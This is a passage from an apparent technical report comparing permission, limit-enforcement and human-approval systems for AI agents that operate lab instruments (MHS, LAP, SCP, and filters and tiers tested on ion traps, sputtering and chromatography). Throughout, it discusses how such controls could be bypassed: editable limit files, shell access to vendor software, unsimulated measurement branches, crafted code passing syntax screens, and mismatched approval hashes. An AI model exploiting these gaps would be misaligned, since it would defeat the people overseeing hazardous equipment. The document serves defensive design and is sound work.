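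| EPICS | Reading or writing a field, by user, computer and machine state | Input/output controller | The rules file and the limits on each record | Accepted, or reduced to 42 °C if the record has that maximum |
| OCS | Starting or stopping an operation, by password level and device state | Device program | Any comparison of values | Accepted, unless the developer wrote a check |
| SiLA 2 | Calls without a valid token or lock, and values outside a declared range | SiLA server, or client software in some cases | Which features to include, and whether the server enforces constraints | Refused if the declared maximum is 42 °C and the server enforces it |
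| MCP | Calls without the right scope, and values outside the schema | Tool server | Whether to use authorization, and which ranges to declare | Refused if the schema's maximum is 42 °C and the server validates inputs |

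## Standards written for agents that operate instruments

Engineers designed OPC UA, EPICS and SiLA 2 for programs that already know which command to send. An AI agent may be using a device for the first time and have to find out what it does and which settings are safe. Three standards proposed since December 2025 take this into account: Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), LAP from a company called Shiyanjia Lab, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Science Context Protocol (SCP). LAP sets out in the most detail how an instrument should refuse a command, but it has not been implemented.

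### What Anthropic has published about MHS

Anthropic developed MHS with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. The standard centres on a driver with two basic commands, read and write, which work the same way on every device. The driver also describes its device in a common format, so agents and devices can find each other on a network without a purpose-built translator.

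A device's code leaves out much that an agent needs to know, such as the weight of a robot arm. The owner adds these facts to the driver as tags in everyday language, either by typing them or by answering questions from an agent. Owners can also give the agent a manual, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic’s New AI Lets Lab Machines Talk To Each Other*. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file, which Anthropic says covers what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced".

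An agent can control the device through MCP, a command line or code files. With code files, it chains commands for one or more devices into a program. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. Once such a script is running, a limit in the agent's prompt has no effect on it, because the model is no longer choosing each step.

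### Telling the agent about a limit and enforcing it

The reference file tells the agent about a limit. Separately, it may state the number that the driver enforces. Suppose the file for the heating block gives a maximum of 42 °C. An agent that reads the file may avoid higher temperatures, just as it might if the same rule were in a prompt. But if the agent has misread "98", the limit holds only if the driver checks every write command against 42 °C.

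The two numbers could also differ. If the file lists 42 °C but the driver enforces 110 °C, the agent may try a doubtful value because it expects the driver to reject anything dangerous. The opposite mismatch does less harm, because the driver only rejects some commands that the agent expected to work. It would be safest for the driver to copy the number it enforces into the file.

Anthropic's description suggests that tags may also be used to set the limits. Tags are sentences, so a program would have to turn "keep it near body temperature when there are cells in it" into a number and a condition. If a language model does this, it could misread the sentence during set-up. A person can check one short file more easily than thousands of commands, but any error they miss will affect every later run. The danger is greatest if the same agent drafts the tag and runs the experiment, since it might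 make the same mistake both times.

Amazon Web Services is taking part in the preview and adding MHS to Strands Robots, its library for connecting agents to robots. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes devices that declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents that operate within them "by default". This is the clearest public sign that the limits are meant to bind the agent, though users can often change defaults. The post describes the safety design as still under validation.

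Strands Robots also shows why the device should enforce the limit. The same agent code can move a simulated arm or a real one, and a programmer switches between them by changing one argument. An agent that isn't told which arm it controls may mistake the real one for a simulation, so the real arm's driver needs its own speed limit.

The difference between informing an agent of a limit and enforcing it may also have legal consequences. A vendor could use an MHS file to limit the speed and angles of a heavy arm, and TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that such a file might be a safety component under the EU's Machinery Regulation. If the driver enforces a fixed speed, that may well be a safety function, though not one that needs the stricter assessment for machine learning. If the file only informs the agent, the arm's safe speed depends on a language model, which the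 manufacturer would find much harder to justify.

### What remains unknown about MHS

Anthropic hasn't explained publicly what the driver does with a value above the maximum. It might reject the command, as the heating block's driver should, or reduce the value to the maximum, as EPICS does. It might also pass the command on with a warning, which would give no protection.

It is also unclear who may change a limit. The manufacturer, the laboratory manager and the student running the experiment might all have reasons to do so. If the limits are in an ordinary file on a computer where the agent has a command line, the agent might be able to edit them too. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation, driver integrity or audit logs.

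Commands sent by any of the three control routes should meet the same check if the check is in the driver and every command goes through it. However, a command line often gives access to other programs, and an agent that can start the vendor's own software from there may be able to operate the device without the MHS driver. Devices can also communicate directly with each other, at "bare-metal speed" according to a description quoted by R&D World. A liquid handler might then send a robot arm to collect a plate, and it isn't public whether that command would meet the same limits as one from an agent. A laboratory in the preview could test whether the limits apply everywhere by sending the same excessive value by every route.

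Anthropic also has not described how anyone would discover a wrong tag. It acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and an expert could reasonably start by reviewing the limits that Claude helped write.

As of early October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the specification, a security model or its promised safety guidance. It plans to release findings from the preview in that guidance when it makes MHS open source. In late September, NDTV Profit still described the free release as a plan. Laboratories in the preview may already know the answers to some of these questions, but nobody outside the preview can check them.

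### How LAP organises a laboratory

Zhu and colleagues have published a much fuller design. They argue that MCP connects agents to tools and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other, but neither suits instruments, which can serve only one experiment at a time, use up real samples and can injure people.

LAP has five roles. A Research Agent is an AI agent that plans and requests experiments. An Instrument Agent is a program that translates requests for one instrument's driver and tracks that instrument's interlocks, calibration and reservations. It doesn't have to contain a language model, so "instrument server" is a clearer name. A human Safety Authority approves hazardous operations. Laboratories with several instruments can add a Lab Coordinator, which checks for dangers that arise between instruments. They can also list their equipment in a Federation Registry, a directory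 that helps outside agents find instruments but never passes commands to the instruments.

Each instrument server publishes an InstrumentCard, a machine-readable description digitally signed by the laboratory. The example in the specification is for an X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals from the angles at which they scatter X-rays. The card describes one operation, a scan between 5 and 120 degrees that takes about 20 minutes and costs $8. It also lists the shutter and the closed door as interlocks and gives the date the calibration expires.

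The card resembles the MHS reference file, but LAP explicitly requires the instrument server to reject or abort any task that goes outside the card's limits. Zhu and colleagues leave the method to whoever builds the server, arguing that the vendor understands the device best. A laboratory still has to test whether a particular server enforces the limits.

An agent must reserve an instrument before it can change anything, and it can also reserve a sample. While it has an exclusive reservation, the server refuses state-changing tasks from other agents. The reservation expires unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent cannot block the instrument for long. Each new reservation has a higher number than the last, which lets the server refuse a late command sent under an earlier reservation. The reservation may also include a budget. If the budget is $80 and each scan costs $8, the server refuses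 the eleventh scan even though it is as safe as the first ten. An emergency stop doesn't have to wait for another agent's reservation to end.

Agents can submit exact settings or describe a goal in ordinary language. If an agent describes a goal, the server proposes settings for it to confirm. For a request that says only "scan this sample", the server returns questions about the start angle, end angle and step size, and lists any values it had to assume. For "warm the sample to 98", a good server might list Celsius as an assumption, which would give someone a chance to catch the mistake if the instruction meant Fahrenheit. Zhu and colleagues don't count this as a safety mechanism, because the proposal may come from a language model and because the agent can skip the step and submit 98 °C directly.

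LAP sorts operations into four classes, which are a kind of capability tier.

| Class | Operations | What the server requires |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | A valid identity, and a reservation or credential for the instrument; an expired one counts until the next reservation |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and not hazardous | A reservation and settings within limits |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | Also a person's approval or a standing permission |
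| S3 | Hazardous, such as lasers, high voltage or robots near people | Also a Safety Authority's signature for the task, and interlocks in the safe position |

### One laser operation under LAP

The specification's worked example includes a laser anneal, which heats a thin film to improve its structure. The steps below follow that operation with invented numbers. The laser accepts settings up to 30 watts, and the agent plans to run it at 2 watts for 10 seconds.

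1. The agent reads the InstrumentCard, which puts the operation in class S3, and reserves the laser.
2. It submits a task with the power, the duration and proof of its reservation. The server checks that the settings are within limits and that the calibration is current.
3. The task has no approval yet, so the server puts it in a state called safety-hold and asks for one. The laser stays off.
4. A person reads the settings, the side effects and the hazard class, and signs an authorization token. The token names the task, the instrument and the operation. It also contains an expiry time, a number that the server will accept only once, and a hash of the settings.
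5. The agent passes the token to the server, which calculates the hash again from the settings in the task. If the two hashes match, the signature is valid and the interlocks are in the safe position, the server fires the laser.
6. The server records the token as used. The signed result includes the settings, their hash and the token.

A hash is a short code computed from the settings, and in practice changing any setting changes the hash. Before computing it, the server converts the settings to standard units and puts them in a fixed order, so 2 watts and 2,000 milliwatts give the same hash.

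Suppose that after the person has signed, the agent decides the film needs more heat and raises the power to 20 watts. A device bound of 30 watts would allow this, but the new settings have a different hash, so the server rejects the token and the laser stays off until someone approves 20 watts. The token would also fail if the agent tried to use it for a second shot at 2 watts. A general permission to use the laser would have allowed both shots.

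If someone opens the door during the operation, the task moves to a state called paused-fault. LAP allows the task either to fail or to resume automatically once the interlock closes. A laboratory should probably choose failure for a laser, because the person who opened the door may now be inside.

The approval has a possible weak point because the server's request reaches the person through the AI agent. LAP requires the request to contain readable settings as well as the hash. If the approval software only displays the text it receives and signs the accompanying hash, a garbled request could show 2 watts when the hash was calculated from 20 watts. To prevent this, the software should calculate the hash from the numbers it displays.

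Even a perfect token protects only the settings that the person approved. If the scientist asked for 0.2 watts and the agent misread this as 2, a hurried colleague may sign for 2 watts, and the laser will then fire at ten times the requested power. Zhu and colleagues accept that a careless approver defeats the mechanism and that frequent requests make carelessness more likely. They recommend standing permissions for frequent S2 operations, so that people are asked about individual tasks only when the hazard is serious and rare. For S3 operations, they suggest limiting the rate of requests or requiring two signatures.

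### The heating block under LAP

LAP assigns a class to each operation, whatever value the agent requests. Most laboratories would probably put "set temperature" in S1, and then nobody would have to approve a request for 98 °C. A laboratory could instead define two operations, one for incubating cells with a maximum of 42 °C and one for heating DNA with a maximum of 110 °C. The server would then refuse to incubate cells at 98 °C, but the agent would still have to choose the right operation.

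LAP also lets information travel with a sample. For example, an instrument that makes an air-sensitive compound records the sensitivity, and the next instrument must check that record before anyone loads the sample. If a similar record gave the cells' maximum temperature, the block could accept 98 °C in the morning and refuse it in the afternoon. This would work only if someone had created the record and put the right dish in the block. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LAP cannot detect a mislabelled sample or confirm that a technician loaded the correct one.

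The instrument's labels can also be wrong. A laboratory might put a hazardous operation in S1, through carelessness or to avoid approvals, and its signature on the card would still be valid. Even the card in the diffractometer example has a doubtful label, since it marks the scan both as reversible and as consuming the sample. Zhu and colleagues propose that the community set a minimum class for each operation on each type of instrument. That would first require an agreed list of instrument types, which does not exist yet.

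LAP v0.1 is a design specification that has not been implemented. Its developers plan to begin with a simulated diffractometer on a laptop and a set of automatic tests, including one that changes an approved setting and checks that the token stops working. The hash check uses well-established cryptography, so it should work. It is much less certain that busy scientists would read the requests, classify operations honestly and keep the cards up to date, and a simulation can't test whether they would.

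### The Science Context Protocol

*SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) puts its checks in a central hub. An agent registers an experiment with the hub, which checks the agent's identity and permissions for that experiment. The hub then passes calls to servers that offer data, software tools and physical instruments. It follows the experiment through planning, execution and monitoring, then archives it with its logs and a record of where the results came from.

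Permissions for each experiment could help with the heating block. The biologist's DNA run and cell culture would be separate experiments, so the hub could give them different permissions even though the same person and agent were responsible for both. To stop the 98 °C command, the permission would have to limit the temperature as well as access to the block.

A hub also checks commands far from the heater, so a script that reaches the block over the local network would bypass those checks. Zhu and colleagues criticise the hub as a single point of trust and possible failure, and say that SCP has no equivalent of LAP's hazard classes and tokens. They are promoting a rival design, though they also call SCP "a serious and practical contribution".

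Unlike LAP, SCP is in use. It runs on the Intern-Discovery platform, which has more than 1,600 tools. That count includes software, so it gives little indication of how many instruments SCP controls, and it doesn't measure how often SCP has refused a dangerous command.

### The three designs compared

| | MHS | LAP | SCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Not public; probably the driver | Instrument server, plus the Lab Coordinator for dangers between instruments | Central hub |
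| Default rule | Agents work within declared limits, according to Strands Agents; the rule for a device without limits is not public | Refuse settings outside the limits, and S2 and S3 tasks without approval; allow other routine tasks | Check permissions for each experiment |
| Human approval | No public procedure | A token for each S3 task; a token or standing permission for S2 | No equivalent of LAP's tokens, according to Zhu and colleagues |
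| Device state | Agents can read it, and devices declare interlocks; how these affect a command is not public | Reservations, interlocks, calibration and task states such as safety-hold | Tracks the stage of the experiment; has sessions but no exclusive reservations, according to Zhu and colleagues |
| Logging | No public details | Signed results with settings, hash and any token | Logs and origin of results for each experiment |
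| Maturity | Research preview since August 2026 | Design without an implementation | In use on one platform |

None of the three clearly applies default deny to everything an agent might do. HACP, a separate draft protocol on the website of the internet standards body IETF, comes closer. It gives control of the hardware to a program that checks every operation against a list of permitted ones, and the agent has no command shell. MHS deliberately offers a command line, which makes it more flexible, but a laboratory then has to restrict what else the agent can start from there.

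### Whether laboratories should share one standard

The first argument for a common standard is that it leaves programmers fewer links to write. If ten kinds of agent each need a custom link to twenty instruments, programmers have to write 200 links. With a shared protocol they write 30, one for each agent and one for each instrument. Zhu and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley whose 28 devices each needed a custom adapter. Each adapter gives a programmer another chance to forget a limit or confuse two units.

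With a shared check, many laboratories can inspect and test the same code, and a group that finds a way around the limit can report it to all the others. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that Anthropic is also helping manufacturers build instruments with MHS already installed. A manufacturer usually knows better than a new customer what would damage its machine.

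A standard that works with any model also lets a laboratory keep the same limits when it switches agents. Forlini quotes Jonah Cool of Anthropic, who doesn't want scientists to be locked in to one vendor.

The main objection to a shared standard is that every laboratory would share its mistakes. As an invented example, suppose 100 laboratories write their own checks and each has a 5% chance of making a serious error. On average, five laboratories have a faulty check, probably with different faults. If they all use one shared check instead, and careful review reduces the chance of a serious error to 1%, the average falls to one faulty laboratory, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 have the same fault at once. A standard can therefore reduce the expected number of failures while making a very widespread one more likely.

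Older protections are worth keeping when a new standard is added. LAP can run on top of SiLA 2 or OPC UA, and NDTV Profit describes MHS as a possible layer above existing systems. If a SiLA 2 server already enforces a maximum of 42 °C, it will still refuse a request for 98 °C that the new layer lets through. A hard-wired cut-out is even more independent of the new layer.

A shared format also doesn't ensure that anyone chooses good limits. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to declare wide limits, because customers complain when an instrument blocks a legitimate job. Manufacturers also rarely know what a customer will put in the instrument. The heating block's manufacturer could comply with a standard while declaring a maximum of 110 °C, and a laboratory that bought the block for its built-in safety limits might not think to add a lower limit for its cells.

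Faster integration could make this worse. Anthropic estimates that MHS reduces integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Some of that time went to repetitive programming, but specialists may also have used it to learn how the equipment fails. A laboratory that connects a new instrument in an hour should use some of the time saved to decide what the agent must not do with it.

On balance, the argument for sharing the checking code is stronger than the argument for sharing the limits. Comparing a requested temperature with a maximum is the same task in every laboratory, and everyone gains if many people test the code that does it. The maximum depends on what is in the block at the time, so the laboratory has to set it.

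## Permission systems tested on working instruments

Five research groups have built permission systems for agents and reported what happened when agents used them. Four used real instruments, and the fifth used virtual ones. Each group tested its own system, and most worked in a single laboratory, so the results are good evidence that such designs can work but weaker evidence of how often they would fail elsewhere.

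### A filter that runs each script in simulation first

An ion trap uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum, where lasers cool and control them. At Duke University, Wang and colleagues let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write the programs for an ion-trap experiment. The control system, ARTIQ, times laser and radio-frequency pulses to the nanosecond. A single tool call can submit a script that contains many hardware operations, so a range check on the call itself would do little. A filter therefore works out what the script would make the hardware do.

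1. The agent submits its script as a tool call. A syntax check reads the code without running it and rejects scripts that contain forbidden commands, such as those that would give the script access to the host computer.
2. The filter runs the script on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the real devices. This simulation produces a trace, a list of every frequency, amplitude, voltage and on-off pulse that the script would send.
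3. The filter compares each operation in the trace with the limits that the operator has set for that device. A single value beyond its limit blocks the script.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues an authorization token for this call with these exact contents. The token works once.
5. The filter passes the call to the tool server, and ARTIQ runs the script on the hardware. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records the decision.

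If the filter cannot determine whether to allow a call, for instance because the simulation computer is offline, it blocks the call and refers it to a person. The operator can also issue tokens by hand for sensitive actions. Most tokens in this system need no human involvement, unlike LAP's, which always need a person's signature.

The simulation can find an excessive value that appears nowhere in the code. Suppose a device has a maximum amplitude of 1.0. A script starts at 0.5 and adds 0.01 on each of 100 passes through a loop. The starting amplitude and the increment are both below the limit, but the trace shows the amplitude rising to 1.5.

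Simulating a script takes time, so the filter stores its approvals and issues a new token without another simulation when the agent resubmits an identical script. If the operator lowers a limit at noon, however, a script that passed in the morning can still run at the old value until the operator deletes the stored approval. Wang and colleagues accept this lapse in complete mediation because simulating every script again after each change would slow down routine tuning. Storing the simulation trace as well might solve the problem with less delay, since the filter could compare the old trace with the new limits.

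### Branches that the simulation does not follow

A script can choose its next step based on a measurement. For example, it might wait if the detector counts no photons and fire a strong laser pulse if it counts some. The simulator has no ion to measure, and its photon counter always returns zero. The simulated script therefore always waits, so the strong pulse never appears in the trace and the filter never checks it against a limit.

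For a short script, the filter could simulate both results of each measurement. But each measurement with two possible results can double the number of paths, so ten measurements can give 1,024 paths and twenty can give more than a million. If a measurement also decides how often a loop repeats, there may be no fixed number of paths to check.

Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee the limits only for scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on a measurement. The syntax check rejects scripts in which it detects such a dependence. This restriction had little effect on their work, because their calibrations set every operation in advance. It would matter more in an experiment that has to react within a run, for example by resetting an ion according to its measured state. A limit in the device's own controller would cover every branch of such an experiment's script, because the controller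 checks each value it receives.

### Hardware that the agent cannot use

Wang and colleagues kept the agent from using the most hazardous equipment, including the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber to make molecular ions and the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. The valve and its high-voltage line appear in the simulated trace, and the filter rejects any script that operates them. The filter cannot check the oven's power supply, which is on a separate cable outside ARTIQ, and the agent has no connection to it.

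A numerical limit would probably not protect these devices well. Opening a gas valve at the wrong moment can do harm at any setting, and the trace contains no information about the state of the vacuum. Leaving a device unconnected is also more reliable than denying access to it, because denial works only if the filter works, but a person then has to operate the equipment.

The agent could still do useful work under the restrictions. It built a full set of calibrations and cooled the ions close to their lowest energy of motion. It also used a waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which lengthened the coherence time of the ion's quantum state from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds. The generator was outside the simulation, so the agent needed tokens from a person to control it. The operator had to step in repeatedly during this work because the agent kept refining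 methods that had stopped improving. The filter could not block these attempts because they were all within the limits.

### What 1,932 test scripts showed

To find the filter's weak points, Wang and colleagues tested it with 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and others by hand. They predicted each script's outcome and compared the prediction with the filter's response. About 250 more tests checked internal functions such as token handling. They used live control hardware at the University of Maryland, with no ions in the trap.

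The filter approved all 631 realistic calibrations in the scripts. It refused every intended action that went beyond a configured limit, including actions whose values built up over loops or were inside a recorded pulse sequence. Attempts to use a token twice, or for a different tool, also failed.

The filter made no false rejections in 631 scripts, so its true false-rejection rate is probably below about 0.5% if those scripts resemble the laboratory's future work. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the filter's design, which uses no language model or other source of randomness. This design ensures that the same script always gets the same decision, but a fixed rule can also reject the same good script every time. The filter might therefore reject more good scripts for unfamiliar kinds of experiments.

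The tests also showed that deliberately crafted code could pass the syntax screen. To address this, Wang and colleagues propose replacing the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. This would apply default deny to the code itself, but it would also reject some legitimate scripts.

The Maryland laboratory's own summary, QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, states that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only if "unsafe" excludes the cases that Wang and colleagues assign to the operator. For example, several channels feeding one laser beam may each stay within their own limits while their combined power is too high. The filter catches this only if the operator has also set a limit on the total. The filter also doesn't check settings left over from an earlier run, because it examines only what the current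 script commands.

Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the filter treats devices that the operator has not listed. In their description of the design, the filter blocks calls to these devices and refers them to a person, which would make it default deny. In their results, however, they list such devices as out of scope and state that calls to them pass. The source code is public, so a laboratory that wants to adopt the filter can settle the question by sending a command to a harmless unlisted device.

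The simulator also doesn't reproduce every feature of every driver, so the hardware may do something the trace doesn't show. And code can still run without review through a separate route, which Wang and colleagues kept for efficiency but plan to close.

### A coating machine with three capability tiers

Penkov and colleagues protected their sputtering system differently. Their agent was making an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The thickness of one pair, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres, and the agent controlled it by choosing how long to deposit each layer.

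Its tool server offers 17 tools, each matching an operation the control application already had. The tools fall into three capability tiers, and each tier includes the ones above it in this table.

| Tier | Tools added | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspecting devices, interlocks, alarms, logs and past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Validating, uploading, starting and aborting a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Sending a command directly to a device |

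The agent presents a key that carries one of these tiers. The tool server only forwards the agent's calls, and the control application checks each command against the key's tier. The laboratory can also set a maximum tier for the whole installation. If the maximum is Recipe, a Manual key works only as a Recipe key. The interlocks sit below the tiers and also apply to people at the operator panels. The application refuses all direct device commands while a recipe is running.

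The agent had a Recipe key, so it could not switch on a power supply by itself. When something went wrong, the agent wrote short test recipes to find the cause.

A separate permission limited the agent's account in the electronic laboratory notebook to reading and writing one project, and people entered the results that determined the agent's score. Before the experiment, Penkov and colleagues searched the notebook from the agent's account for the earlier reference samples and found nothing. The agent therefore could not copy an old recipe or improve its score by editing a result.

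Before making any mirrors, Penkov and colleagues decided that the agent would pass if its mirror's period was within 3% of that of a mirror made from a person's recipe in the same software. They never made that comparison mirror, so they compared the agent's mirrors with the 6.85-nanometre target. The first two mirrors, both made from one recipe, were 20.5% and 19.6% too thick per period. Carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent calculated new deposition times, and the next mirror was within 2.26% of the target. A second correction reduced the error to 0.79%.

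The permissions were the same throughout, so this improvement came from measuring the mirrors. Without the comparison mirror, it is also unclear how a person would have done under the same conditions.

### Three events that passed the safety layer

Penkov and colleagues describe three events that their safety layer did not stop.

- **An empty holder.** The operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine carried out the whole recipe with nothing to coat. It has no sensor for the glass, so neither the interlocks nor the agent could detect the mistake.
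- **A wrong rate for one layer.** The agent took a ruthenium rate measured on layers about 1.5 nanometres thick and used it for a base layer that should have been 19.7 nanometres. That layer came out at about 13 nanometres.
- **A valid recipe with a period 20% too long.** The validator found no fault in the recipe behind the first two mirrors, because it checks whether a recipe is well formed and has no model of how fast a film grows.

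A thickness measurement on the same day revealed the missing glass, and X-ray measurements revealed the other two errors. A sensor and an interlock could prevent the first error from happening again. No simple interlock would have caught the carbon error, because the laboratory's own records contained the wrong rate.

A potentially more serious error in the machine's configuration swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. Penkov found this while preparing instructions for the agent and corrected it before the mirror runs. Until then, a recipe could match the machine's description and still open the wrong valve. Permissions also depend on correct labels, since a rule against opening the nitrogen valve would have blocked argon and allowed nitrogen.

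The laboratory had limits on how fast the power could rise, how thick a film could be and how long a run could last, but these were written policies that the operator applied, not interlocks. The control application could probably enforce several of them as device bounds.

### An accepted command may not have been carried out

The sputtering system reports success before the physical action takes place, and an interlock may still stop that action. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the device's state with a second call after every command.

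If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the command ran. Sending it again may be worse than doing nothing, because a second command to toggle a valve would reverse the first. The tool server therefore retries only commands that read information.

Stopping a run has the same problem. The abort call returns at once, but the full shutdown takes about 30 seconds, and a message box on the operator's screen can delay it until someone closes the box. Someone who relies on the agent's report that the run was aborted might open the equipment too early. Pausing was no safer, because the machine's configuration defined no hold state. When a recipe paused on a fault, the valves stayed open and the gas kept flowing.

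The second reading can also be wrong. On the first attempts to use the real chamber, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but the reading sent to the agent was out of date. The agent could not detect that the plasma, the ionized gas needed for coating, was missing. Penkov, who was at the machine, noticed and ordered the run to stop. Measuring the plasma directly would be more reliable than using the on/off status reported by the power supply's software.

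These are among 16 recorded faults that the agent's runs exposed in the software, the configuration and the surrounding procedures. Penkov founded and owns the company that sells the control application and the notebook, and another author is a director of the firm that built the machine. They disclose these interests, and their account is more credible because it includes so many faults in their own product. But nobody deliberately tried to defeat the tiers or interlocks. The description of these protections comes from the documentation and the source code, so it is better evidence of how they should work than of how they would respond to an attack.

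### A verifier for quantum sensing

In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) used an agent to study single defects in diamond that respond to magnetic fields. The agent ran on its own computer with no direct access to the instrument drivers. It requested measurements through a shared folder, and a verifier written in ordinary code accepted a request only if no other job was waiting or running, every number was within its allowed range, and the request met the hardware safety rules.

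The agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed three projects lasting 18.9, 6.3 and 22.2 hours. Two needed no human input after the initial request. The agent could design new measurement sequences, which had to pass the same checks, but it needed a person's approval to change the control code.

During the 22.2-hour project, the agent misread an instruction in its own notes not to treat a successful curve fit as sufficient proof that a resonance was present. It applied the instruction too broadly and stopped using the fit to find the resonance's frequency. It used the lowest measured point instead, which could leave a calibration error in later measurements. Those measurements passed the verifier, and the agent recognized the possible error only after a person advised it. A range check cannot catch this kind of misreading, because the wrong frequency was also permitted.

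Isogawa and colleagues tested the agent's reasoning separately, using recorded data. In one test, models had to say whether a measurement contained a resonance. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 53% of the cases that had none. When the prompt required models to calculate the expected signal first, this error rate stayed between 0 and 3.7% for all three models tested. This worked, but it still depended on the model following an instruction. These tests did not measure the verifier.

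It is also unclear where the verifier runs. The system diagram shows the check on the experiment computer, but in the method description, the agent's software writes the job file after the check. The location matters because the agent can run its own Python code, and a check on the experiment computer would apply to every job in the folder, whichever program wrote it.

### Consent for each change to a notebook

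InstrMCP connects agents to physics instruments through a notebook, a document of program code and its results. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe its three consent levels in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. In safe mode, the agent can only read. In unsafe mode, it can also edit and run code, but a scientist has to approve each edit or run in a dialog box. In dangerous mode, InstrMCP approves everything automatically.

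The dialog gives the scientist a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the instrument, but one approval can cover many steps. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a single piece of code sweeps a magnet from −9 to 9 tesla in 200 steps. The scientist has to notice a wrong number before approving the code, because the dialog doesn't appear again during the sweep. A program also scans the code for dangerous commands, but nobody has tested that scan against deliberate attempts to get past it.

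Cai and colleagues ran ten agent configurations five times on each of 37 tasks (1,850 runs). The agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46% of those for analysing them. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for only about 1.5% of the lost marks. These figures suggest that agents can operate a notebook-controlled instrument fairly well, though the instruments were virtual and had few of the faults and delays of real ones.

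The runs did not test the consent levels, because they all used dangerous mode. This was reasonable for virtual instruments, which an agent cannot damage. A useful next test would be to put errors into some of the code and count how many the scientists approve. Cai and colleagues accept that for high-risk operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, laboratories would need interlocks as well as consent.

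### One approval for a whole campaign

A chromatography system in Toronto falls between these approaches because a person approves a set of limits for a whole series of measurements. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of the instrument, which separates a chemical mixture and identifies its parts. People prepared a plate of 28 small samples, most of them attempts to make a dye with different oxidants. The agent chose the order of the measurements and interpreted the results.

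Before the series began, a researcher approved its objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could submit anything. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples.

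Of the agent's 465 tool calls, the software refused or deferred 12.

| Reason | Calls | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet turned on the switch | 1 | Agent service |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent service |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent service |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Agent service |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
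| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

None of these refusals involved a dangerous setting, and the agent never requested an unapproved method. The checks mainly prevented wasted samples and conflicts over the instrument. The agent responded sensibly. When the switch was off, it posted its request for the researcher to review, and when the queue was full, it waited.

The three refusals by the service on the instrument computer are the closest to an instrument-level permission, because they apply to requests from any program that uses that service. The other nine apply only to requests made through the agent service. After the period covered by the table, the service on the instrument computer also refused a request because someone was using the instrument through the manufacturer's software. A queue that tracks only its own jobs can miss this kind of conflict.

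The injection limit was easier to change than its designers intended. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and wanted to raise the limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the record without passing through the approval step. The researcher had a legitimate reason for the change, as the Bayer operators did when they needed a lower start-up temperature. The agent had also made 11 injections before the campaign, which did not count towards the limit.

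Liu and colleagues did not use the emergency stop during the experiment. They describe their checks as operational rather than chemical because the system does not assess whether a proposed reaction is hazardous.

In later simulations with the recorded data, the injection limit changed how the agent worked. With tight limits, the agent usually measured the best sample at about its seventh injection. With enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one only at the 21st. The effect needs confirmation because there was only one run at the largest limit. If it is real, a budget influences which experiments the agent chooses as well as preventing waste.

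### The five systems compared

| System | What it checks | Where it checks | What its builders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped ions (Wang and colleagues) | Every simulated operation against device limits | Filter between the agent and the tool server | 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests, including deliberate attacks |
| Sputtering (Penkov and colleagues) | The key's tier and the machine's interlocks | Control application | Normal use, with four scored mirrors; no deliberate attacks |
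| Quantum sensing (Isogawa and colleagues) | The queue, parameter ranges and safety rules | Verifier between the agent and the drivers | Three projects; separate tests covered only the agent's reasoning |
| InstrMCP (Cai and colleagues) | The type of tool, a person's consent and the code | Notebook and its server | 1,850 runs on virtual instruments with automatic consent |
| Chromatography (Liu and colleagues) | Campaign limits, approved methods and availability | Agent service and instrument computer | 465 tool calls in one campaign; emergency stop not used |

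Only the trapped-ion filter has undergone a systematic attack, so it has the longest list of known weaknesses. The shorter lists for the other systems do not mean that they are safer. The studies also count different things, such as refused scripts, refused tool calls and badly made mirrors, so their results cannot be combined into a single failure rate.

### Tokens for each command or tiers for each key

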